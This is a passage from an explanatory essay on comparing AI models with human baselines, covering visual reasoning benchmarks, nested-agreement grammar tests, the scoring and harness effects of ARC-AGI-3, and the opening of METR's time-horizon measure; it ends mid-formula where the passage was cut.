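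Burnell and colleagues give LiDAR, which some self-driving cars use to measure distances with laser pulses, as another example of a sense that people lack. Their framework describes a system by where it ranks in a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and they accept that future versions will have to include abilities that no human has. Until then, two systems that differ only in how well they interpret LiDAR would get the same profile.

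### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Some tests now cover the opposite case, pictures that people understand easily and models don't. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models with 522 questions about images and silent videos. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person stops running after a bus. The models answered in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, marked the answers against criteria that people wrote.

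| | All questions | Images | Videos | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 55.6% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.3% | 36.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 47.2% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the picture or video | 6.6% | 2.4% | 11.7% | 4.8% |

The bottom row shows that models can't answer many of the questions from general knowledge. The marking doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since models from two other companies agreed with Claude's marks more than 95% of the time.

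The human score is less informative than it looks. It comes from twenty paid annotators, and each question seems to have had only one human answer. The annotators felt sure about 459 questions and unsure about 63, which adds up to 522, the number of questions in the test. The selection process also made a high score likely. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and the researchers kept only the 15% on which reviewers at three successive stages all agreed. *StateSight* (2026), another visual test with a small human sample, uses its thirty volunteers' results only to check that people can understand the questions, not to estimate how well the population would do. The human score in Humanity's Sixth Sense is best read the same way. Even if ordinary adults scored 20 points lower than the annotators, they would still be well ahead of every model.

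Some of the official answers are debatable. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from a company that helped build the test, includes a question about which side of the frame a traveller in a landscape painting entered from. The official answer is the bottom edge. Three leading models gave "the lower-left side" on every attempt, which many people would call nearly right. For questions about people's thoughts and feelings, Guo and colleagues treat a score as agreement with their annotators, who came from a narrow range of backgrounds, not as the truth about the people in the picture.

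It is also unclear whether the test measures intuition, as its makers intended. They wanted to test what people infer beyond what is visible, so they rejected any question that could be answered by seeing one detail more clearly. Yet when they sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, they attributed 53% to misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or which way a person was facing. They attributed another 41% to failing to infer something hidden, and 5% to faulty logic. A low score may therefore show that a model misread the scene, not that it lacks intuition.

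Models do much better on some other video tests. *Perception Test 2026* (2026), the summary of a yearly competition, reports that the best accuracy on its multiple-choice questions rose from 81.2% in 2025 to 91.4% in 2026. These questions differ from those of Guo and colleagues, and their answer options let a model succeed by elimination, which Guo and colleagues wanted to prevent. A claim about whether models understand video means little without the name of the test.

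### Humanity's First Exam

A model may answer a simple question correctly one day and get it wrong the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. In one question, a picture shows several coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

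The usual score is accuracy on a single attempt. The strict score, called family pass⁴, counts a family only if the model answers all four variants correctly on repeated attempts. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates add up. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent of one another. Four attempts at each of four variants make 16 answers, and the chance that all are right is

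0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

On that assumption, the strict score should be about 61%. The models scored much higher, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families, and they answer most families correctly every time.

The top five reached 100% on the most generous count, which gives credit if any of four attempts succeeds. In Firestone's terms, they may have the competence and sometimes fail to perform, but one success is weak evidence of ability, because someone guessing on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. Consistency also separated models on harder material in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which asked them 161 questions about scientific images three times each. The models solved similar numbers at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 questions correctly all three times.

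People also make mistakes, which critics of AI easily forget. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. If the people who took Humanity's Sixth Sense made independent mistakes at their average rate, they would get four questions in a row right only 75% of the time. Those questions are different and perhaps harder, but the figure shows why strict scores for models should be compared with human scores calculated the same way.

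The researchers chose the starting questions partly because models failed them. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure looked absurd to a human reviewer. The exam shows that such failures exist and what they have in common, but because the questions were selected this way, it can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

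Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), so the number of images doesn't fully explain the 73%. Assuming every question was attempted equally often, a question with an image produced about twice as many errors as one without. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

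### Changing the input to find the cause

Researchers can often tell a missing ability from an unsuitable input by changing the input and repeating the test, as psychologists did with infants and Nim. Describing the boxes in Haznitrama's game in text almost eliminated GPT-5's mistakes, so most of them had come from reading the image. A model's failure on ARC-AGI-3 could also have either cause, because people see the puzzles as images while models can receive them as grids of numbers.

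The same approach works for spelling. If a model miscounts the r's in "raspberry" but gets the count right when someone puts spaces between the letters, the tokens were the problem. Humanity's First Exam has a question in which a model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign. Tokens can't explain a failure there, because the model is given the letters in a picture, just as a person would be.

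In Humanity's Sixth Sense, part of the failure on videos comes from showing the model too few frames. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 points higher when it received up to 500 frames of each video than when it received 10. But missing frames can't explain the whole gap, because Astra also answered only 55.6% of the questions about single images correctly.

Guo and colleagues also gave some models tools to crop and enlarge the pictures, which is roughly what people do when they move their eyes. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, so many of its mistakes came from not looking closely enough. GPT-6 Astra had the best result with tools, at 59.3%. More reasoning without another look helps less, and Kelly and colleagues found that it improved answers to visual questions far less than answers to text questions. Visual weaknesses may still shrink as models improve, and Google's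 *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

Judgements of depth show the clearest sign of a missing ability. In four comparisons of models with and without tools, the tools reduced total failures from 944 to 759, but cases in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. The researchers explain that enlarging a flat image can't restore the depth it has lost. But people saw the same flat images and videos and got 94.9% of the questions about space and physical objects right, so the pictures must contain enough clues. A model that answers questions about people's holiday photographs needs to be able to judge depth from flat images, although a robot could use LiDAR to measure the gap between two parked cars.

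## A grammar test for which people were trained and models were not

Not knowing what the examiner wants can hide an ability, just as poor access to a picture can. In a well-known grammar test, researchers explained the task to the human participants and let them practise, but did neither for the models.

The test uses sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red." One clause sits inside another, so a reader has to match two subjects with their verbs, "keys" with "are" and "man" with "holds". Linguists call this nesting recursion because the grammar applies a rule to its own output. The rule puts a noun phrase inside a larger one, and in principle it can be repeated without limit. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky consider recursion a hallmark of human language, and on that view a model that couldn't handle it would lack something central.

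To test a model, researchers give it a sentence up to a verb and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two possible forms, such as "holds" and "hold". Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

### Practised people and unpractised models

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested 61 Italian students. Each student read 540 Italian sentences on a screen, at two words a second, and pressed a key on noticing an error. A third of the sentences had a singular verb where it should have been plural, or the reverse. Each of the two sessions began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the students saw on the screen whether they had answered correctly.

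The researchers compared the students with an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. It had learned only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, and it got no introduction to the task.

Both the students and the network made more mistakes with the inner verb than with the outer one, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject. The hardest sentences have a phrase like "near the cabinet" between the inner subject and its verb. The students did better than chance on the inner verb in these sentences, by a margin that luck alone would produce about three times in a hundred. The network did worse than chance when one subject was singular and the other plural, because it usually made the inner verb agree with the outer subject.

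*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with eight transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. These made almost no mistakes with the inner verb in short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red", but adding "near the cabinet" could make them perform worse than chance. The researchers concluded that transformers' processing of syntax is brittle compared with people's.

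GPT-2 fell below chance in only one arrangement of nouns, where a singular subject stands between two plurals, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The comparison with people was also loose, because the people had to spot errors in Italian, while most of the models chose between verb forms in English.

### The same test with examples

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the students had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence. He gave the task to versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. He put either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence.

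*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that the smaller model, given only two examples, did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Two examples contain less information than the students' instructions, so it is hard to argue that the prompt gave the models an unfair advantage.

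Lampinen changed both the prompt and the model, from GPT-2 to the much larger Chinchilla. But size alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that GPT-3, which is larger than either version of Chinchilla, also failed to beat chance on the long sentences.

The experiment did not test untrained people, so it is not clear how well they would do. The best clue comes from Lampinen's reanalysis of the students' answers. Millière reports that even after training, the students seem to have been close to guessing the first few times they met a difficult structure. This estimate is rough because it relies on a few early answers per student, but it suggests that people also need some experience with these sentences before they do well.

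### Performance and competence

Linguists have long made allowances of this kind for people. The distinction between performance and competence, which Firestone applied to machines, goes back to Chomsky's 1965 work on grammar. Hardly anyone can follow "The keys that the man that the dog bit holds are red", which nests one relative clause inside another. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition attribute this to limited memory rather than a gap in people's grammar, and a reader with a pencil can work out which verb belongs to which noun. On this view, people have the competence for unlimited nesting, although their performance breaks down after a level or two.

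In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2026), the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf argue for making similar allowances for models. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't mention knowledge, so it doesn't assume that a model knows things as a person does.

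A student may pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent because of panic. Researchers often suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but they seldom consider that it might have failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf think this imbalance comes from a reasonable wish not to attribute human qualities to machines, but they still consider it a bias.

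One form of the bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, and overlook unrelated obstacles that could have caused the failure. Their example is a prompt that shows a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asks it to reply with the number of the better sentence. Models often do worse on this than when researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The prompt requires the model to judge the sentences explicitly, which is a separate skill from making verbs agree.

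Millière and Rathkopf call the other form mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. They would call a model competent at addition if it had learned a general procedure that works for new numbers, even if people add differently. They would not say this of a model that relies on a huge table of memorised sums, because it fails when a sum isn't in the table.

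The nested sentences raise the same issue, because a transformer can look back at every earlier word while a person has to remember them. Whether this disqualifies the model depends on what the test is meant to measure. The Wechsler digit series are meant to test memory, so the model is disqualified there. In a grammar test, limited memory is only an obstacle, and a model without that obstacle may still have to work out which noun goes with which verb.

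### Asking for a verdict or comparing probabilities

The example with "has" and "have" is part of a wider dispute about how to test a model's grammar. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada gave several models 80 English sentences and asked whether each was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models were biased towards answering yes and failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

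In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied that this question also tests whether a model can interpret the phrase "grammatically correct". They wrote a second version of each sentence, changing only the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which version the models gave a higher probability. By this measure the models got nearly everything right except centre embedding, the kind of nesting in the sentence about the keys. People had also done badly on those sentences, getting 47.1% correct.

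The original task also differed slightly in that people pressed one of two keys, while the models could reply freely. When Hu and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the prompt that people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in three of them. The two older models still did little better than guessing, so Dentella's team was right that some models judge sentences poorly when asked. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the answer key more often than people did.

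The answer key is open to question. It counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences of this type. Some of their supposed mistakes may be differences in how people speak.

Leivada and Dentella object to using probabilities because researchers can't get equivalent figures from people. People can also judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They argue that if probability reflected grammar, there should be a cut-off with grammatical sentences above it and ungrammatical ones below.

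Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such cut-off should exist. They write the probability of a string of words s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here m is the message that a writer wants to express, and g is 1 if the writer expresses it grammatically and 0 if not. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. The last term, P(m), is how likely anyone is to express that message, and it can affect a sentence's probability more than grammar does. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message largely removes this effect.

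The theory predicts that models will do well on matched pairs and poorly with a single cut-off, and the English data fit this prediction. GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3 scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers mixed all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they corrected for length and word frequency.

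This is a good answer to the demand for a cut-off, but the difference that Leivada and Dentella pointed out remains, since people can judge a single sentence. The better method depends on the purpose of the test. A linguist studying what a network learns from predicting words can use probabilities, while a publisher who wants a proofreader needs a model that gives correct verdicts when asked. The dispute continues, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) still lists objections to the claim that models genuinely distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

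### When an excuse is legitimate

The prompt, like the obstacles Firestone discussed, can become an excuse for any failure. But it can be hard to tell an excuse from an explanation, as in a dispute about letter puzzles that Millière and Rathkopf discuss. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without extra software.

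For Millière and Rathkopf, an obstacle is a legitimate excuse only if it actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. Lampinen's examples seem to meet the second condition, since knowing what a task involves is different from matching nouns with verbs. Deleting "near the cabinet" would not, because the test is meant to measure keeping track of the subject across those words. Counting in the letter puzzles is a less clear case, since working with an unfamiliar order could reasonably be considered part of the analogy.

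Giving people and models the same help, like giving people and classifiers the same viewing conditions, keeps researchers from making allowances for only one of them. For the nested sentences, researchers could give one new group of people only the two examples from Lampinen's prompt and another group no help. They would also need to consider whether help reveals an ability or teaches it. The models did better with eight examples than with two, so they may have learned something from the prompt, but the students may also have learned from the feedback they got on 540 sentences.

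Researchers should also choose the prompt before they see the test results. Suppose a model guesses on 20 questions with two possible answers each. It has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. But if a researcher tries 50 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt reaches 15 is

1 − (1 − 0.0207)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.65

A researcher who reported only the best prompt would therefore have a 65% chance of crediting a model with an ability it lacks. The usual precaution is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another.

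Studying the inside of a model can show whether an obstacle is separate from the ability. Lakretz and his colleagues had found that an English LSTM relied on two of its 1,300 units to carry singular and plural across long distances. When they switched off either unit, the network's accuracy on sentences that needed it fell towards chance. They therefore predicted that an outer subject would occupy this mechanism and the network would fail to track the inner one, and the Italian test confirmed it. The same mechanism explained the network's successes and its failures, so blaming the prompt would not have been convincing. In 2022 they had no comparable explanation for transformers, so examples might still have helped those models.

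Internal evidence can also show that a model has learned more than its answers suggest. In 2022 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned a form of addition. It had developed a general method while its answers to new problems were still poor. Memorised answers interfered with the method until later training removed them. But finding a method or a piece of information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Switching it off and checking whether the answers change, as Lakretz's team did with the two units, gives stronger evidence.

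## ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of which people to compare with

The students in the Italian grammar test got instructions and practice that the models didn't. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, avoids this imbalance by giving no instructions, so both people and AI models have to find out what the controls do and how to win. But "human level" on these games can still mean very different things depending on which players set it.

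The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation. François Chollet, one of its founders, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, so a good test needs tasks nobody has practised. In the two earlier versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

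The foundation believes that models eventually got practice anyway. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduces the new games, describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved one of the older puzzles. The model received only numbers, but it wrote that 3 was green, the colour the benchmark usually uses for that number.

### Games without instructions

The new benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public and 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned in the earlier ones.

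The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on basic knowledge they expect everyone to have, for instance that objects persist and can block one another. They also had programs press keys at random, up to a million times, to check that luck alone would not win the later levels.

In a public game called ls20, the player carries a symbol through a maze, turns it to match the one at the goal, and has to get there before running out of energy. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ran out of energy on the second level. It had treated the refuelling stations as reusable and went back to an empty one.

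### Who played the games

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, without mentioning AI. The paper reports 486 participants. Each received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game, and played about nine games on average.

ARC Prize had about ten people try each of 414 candidate games and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

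ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten players of r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35 and 2 of 12 solved sp80. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished. Across all 25, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The share is probably lower for the private games, which are harder.

The 42% is only a rough measure of what ordinary people can do. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people hurried through the games with little effort, which probably raised the figure. The payment may have lowered it, because someone stuck on a hard game could earn more by switching to an easier one.

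### What "100%" counts

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that at least two people solved each one. It does not mean that any one person solved, or would solve, all of them.

Two solvers out of ten is also a fairly weak requirement. Suppose that only one person in ten is able to solve a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is

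1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

So about a quarter of such games would pass, and each would count towards the 100%, although nine people in ten can't solve them.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. Its leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%, while its web page gives individual people an average of 60%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the 100% again means at least two people solved each task. On the tasks that ARC Prize uses to rank models, an average of about 4.8 out of nine or ten people solved each task, so the average tester's score was probably 53% or lower. A model that scored 60% would therefore have beaten the average tester while appearing to be 40 points below human level.

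The leaderboard's human score for ARC-AGI-1, 98%, has yet another meaning. It is a score that one person actually achieved. ARC-AGI-2 is much harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, although comparing the two human scores would suggest that it is slightly easier. The paper on the new games says that people need about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and 300 seconds for one in the second.

### The scoring rule

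Models don't get a score for the share of games they solve. ARC Prize uses a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency, which compares the number of moves a model needs with the number a person needed. For each level that the model completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by a reference player, who had also never seen the game. A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves.

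Suppose a model needs 20 actions. If the reference player needed 10, the model earns (10/20)², or 25%. If the reference player needed 14, the model earns (14/20)², or 49%, which is almost twice the score for the same play.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the reference player earns 1%, where a plain ratio would give 10%. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for beating the reference player. (The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after applying the cap, which would allow 1.32, but the text of the paper and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 1.15.)

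A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A cap also stops a model from making up for missing levels by playing the others quickly. If it completes only the first four of five levels, it can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

### From the second-best player to the median

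When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the reference player was the second-best of about ten. In April, ARC Prize changed the reference to the median player on each level and raised the cap from 1.00 to 1.15.

One reason was luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice could prevent them from ever matching the lowest number of moves. A player who happened to choose well could set a standard that others could not reach by reasoning.

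ARC Prize had also noticed that players could easily beat the reference on nearly every level and still score less than 100%. For example, a player might be far better than the reference on the first four levels of a five-level game but need twice as many moves as the reference on the fifth. Under the old cap, this player would score (10 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 75%. Under the new one, the first four levels each count as 1.15 instead of 1.00, so the score is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 85%.

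ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the revised paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. A more lenient reference can't lower a score, so something besides the rule must have changed for GPT-5.4.

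The new reference player is also less ordinary than "median" suggests, because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed the level. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two. Only two of 14 players completed the last level of bp35, so the reference player is the slower of those two, who was still the second-best of all 14. The old rule would have picked the same person, as it would whenever only two or three people complete a level. This is the case for the last level, which has the most weight, in five of the 25 public games.

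### The critics and Chollet's replies

The scoring drew criticism as soon as the benchmark appeared. lairv's Hacker News thread on *ARC-AGI-3* includes complaints from scaling01, a user of the social network X. One was that the "regular people" had signed up to solve puzzles, and that ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of them instead of the average. Another was that the score doesn't show how many levels a model completed.

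Chollet replied in the thread that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, while other benchmarks often use people with doctorates. He thought most readers of the thread could easily beat the second-best player. His reply reasonably answers the worry that the testers were unusually clever, but it doesn't explain why the second-best of them should represent people in general. The April change was largely a concession to the criticism.

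The complaint about completed levels is correct. A model would score about 0.5% if it completed only the first level of every six-level game and took three times as many moves as the reference player. It would also score about 0.5% if it completed the first level at the reference player's pace in one game out of ten and completed no other levels.

The paper cites as its inspiration a robotics measure that scores a robot on how direct a route it takes. That measure uses the plain ratio, so it is a precedent for counting moves but not for squaring the result.

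momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, repeated some of these objections after the change to the median. This critic called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers had chosen the statistics to get a striking result. Other complaints were that the reference varies a lot from level to level, and that ARC Prize had published no average score for people. momom2 estimated from the paper's graphs that the average was between 40% and 80%.

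The 100% counts games that somebody solved, while the 1% is an efficiency score. Models were still far behind people in March, whether or not the score counts efficiency. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the median number of moves, so every completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% in total, so the levels it completed carried at most 12.5% of the weight, which is the most it could have scored under a rule that ignored speed. In comparison, 42% of people's attempts at the public games completed every level.

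### From under 1% to 99.9%

The best model's score rose from 0.50% to 30.2% by July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI looked for the cause in the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model sees.

OpenAI reported two problems with the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a list of moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 grids at one character per cell. As a result, the model had to work out the game again on every turn, and it lost early moves that might have helped it learn the rules.

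OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. That is a more useful human figure than 100%, because it uses the same rule for people and models.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5's score comes from private games, which are harder, so the figures don't show which model is better.

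In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same 55 private games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning and summarises long conversations, as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different reasoning efforts, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers:

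| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of thinking made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness, presumably because a model that loses its earlier conclusions has to work them out again. Oddly, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then did more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

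With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the reference player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The cap on the score hides the size of this lead. A model that needs 7% fewer moves than the reference player gets the same marks as one that needs half as many, and the total can't exceed 100%. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has a ceiling effect only six months after its launch. ARC Prize also records the best first attempt by any tester on each level, which would be a harder reference for the next models.

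Counting only moves also leaves out the cost of thinking. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems outside them. A report by EconoTimes (2026) notes that the scores also don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economic work. (Other definitions name a percentile of people, and so have to choose a reference group just as ARC Prize did.)

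### Which system gets the score

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, although the model and the games were the same. Each score measures the model together with a particular kind of memory.

The Provider Adapter seems closer to the human testers' conditions, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A person who forgot every plan after each move would probably do badly too. But the match isn't exact, because both harnesses allow written notes and the testers had no scratch pad.

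ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. At the launch, Chollet argued that a general intelligence should handle a new task without special help, since ordinary people can. After OpenAI's July results, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

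This distinction is sensible because a harness can contain much of the solution. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another game. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

Some elaborate harnesses don't rely on knowing the answers. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against all its earlier moves, and plan with it before acting. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% this way on the public games, compared with 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software. On the ten hardest games, an older model scored 72.9% with the full system and 58.8% when it had to write its theory in prose. The gain from writing a program suggests that the harness supplies a good way of working and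 not just answers. Whether the model or the harness produces the gain matters to someone measuring what the model can do by itself, but not to a company using the whole system.

### Seeing the grid or planning the moves

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) argues that models are limited by how well they perceive the grid, which they often receive as rows of numbers, rather than by how well they plan moves. ARC Prize had concluded the opposite from the Duke results, reasoning that a model that reaches 97.1% with the right strategy must be able to read the grid. The results support that conclusion only for the game where the model got that score, because the same model made no progress on the other one.

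Banwait's most striking evidence comes from the first level of ls20. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the grid as numbers, it made 200 to 300 moves, kept running into walls and never finished. With a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. When it could also write code, it needed six, compared with about ten for a person. This was a single trial with one model on one level.

He then built a program that turns each grid into a list of objects, facts about their arrangement, and guesses about each object's purpose. On the opening screens of two games, a plain text version of the grid scored 3 out of 28 for how well it conveyed the situation, and the new description scored 25. The grading was not blind, and the description may have supplied some of the answers, since it labels one object as probably the player and another as probably the goal. Of 23 other games, 14 use the keyboard,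 and the program correctly identified the player in only 6 of those.

The comparison most relevant to his claim shows a much smaller effect. Banwait's whole system scored 59.4% on the public games without the description and 63.5% with it. Both results are higher than the 54.8% he lists for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the best commercial model in his comparison. But if perception were the main limit, removing the description should have lowered the score by far more than four points. He also ran each version only once, so part of that difference may be chance.

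On private games his system scored 16.53%, compared with 1.21% for an earlier prize winner under the same limits on hardware and time. A change to the system's memory alone had raised its score from 6.06% to 10.98%. The rise from 10.98% to 16.53% came when he added the full description, but he also changed the memory again at the same time. The results for OpenAI's models also suggest that memory matters a lot, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled while it was still receiving the grids as text.

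Banwait attributes 72% of the points his system lost in the run without the description to "perceptual misinduction", which he defines as a wrong belief about what an object is or does. That covers more than perception. In the game vc33, for example, the system declared a level unsolvable after 739 moves and then wasted another 1,240. If a model doesn't see a wall, the problem is with its input, and a picture may fix it. But ARC Prize wants the games to test, among other things, whether a model can work out what an object does, so a mistake about that is a failure at something the games are meant to measure.

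## METR's time horizon and human working time as a unit of difficulty

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a model makes with the number a person made. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates what AI models can do, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. It times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The model has no time limit. Its score, the time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts.

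Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Each model tries each task about eight times, and software marks the results. The researchers then fit this curve to the model's successes and failures:

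p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

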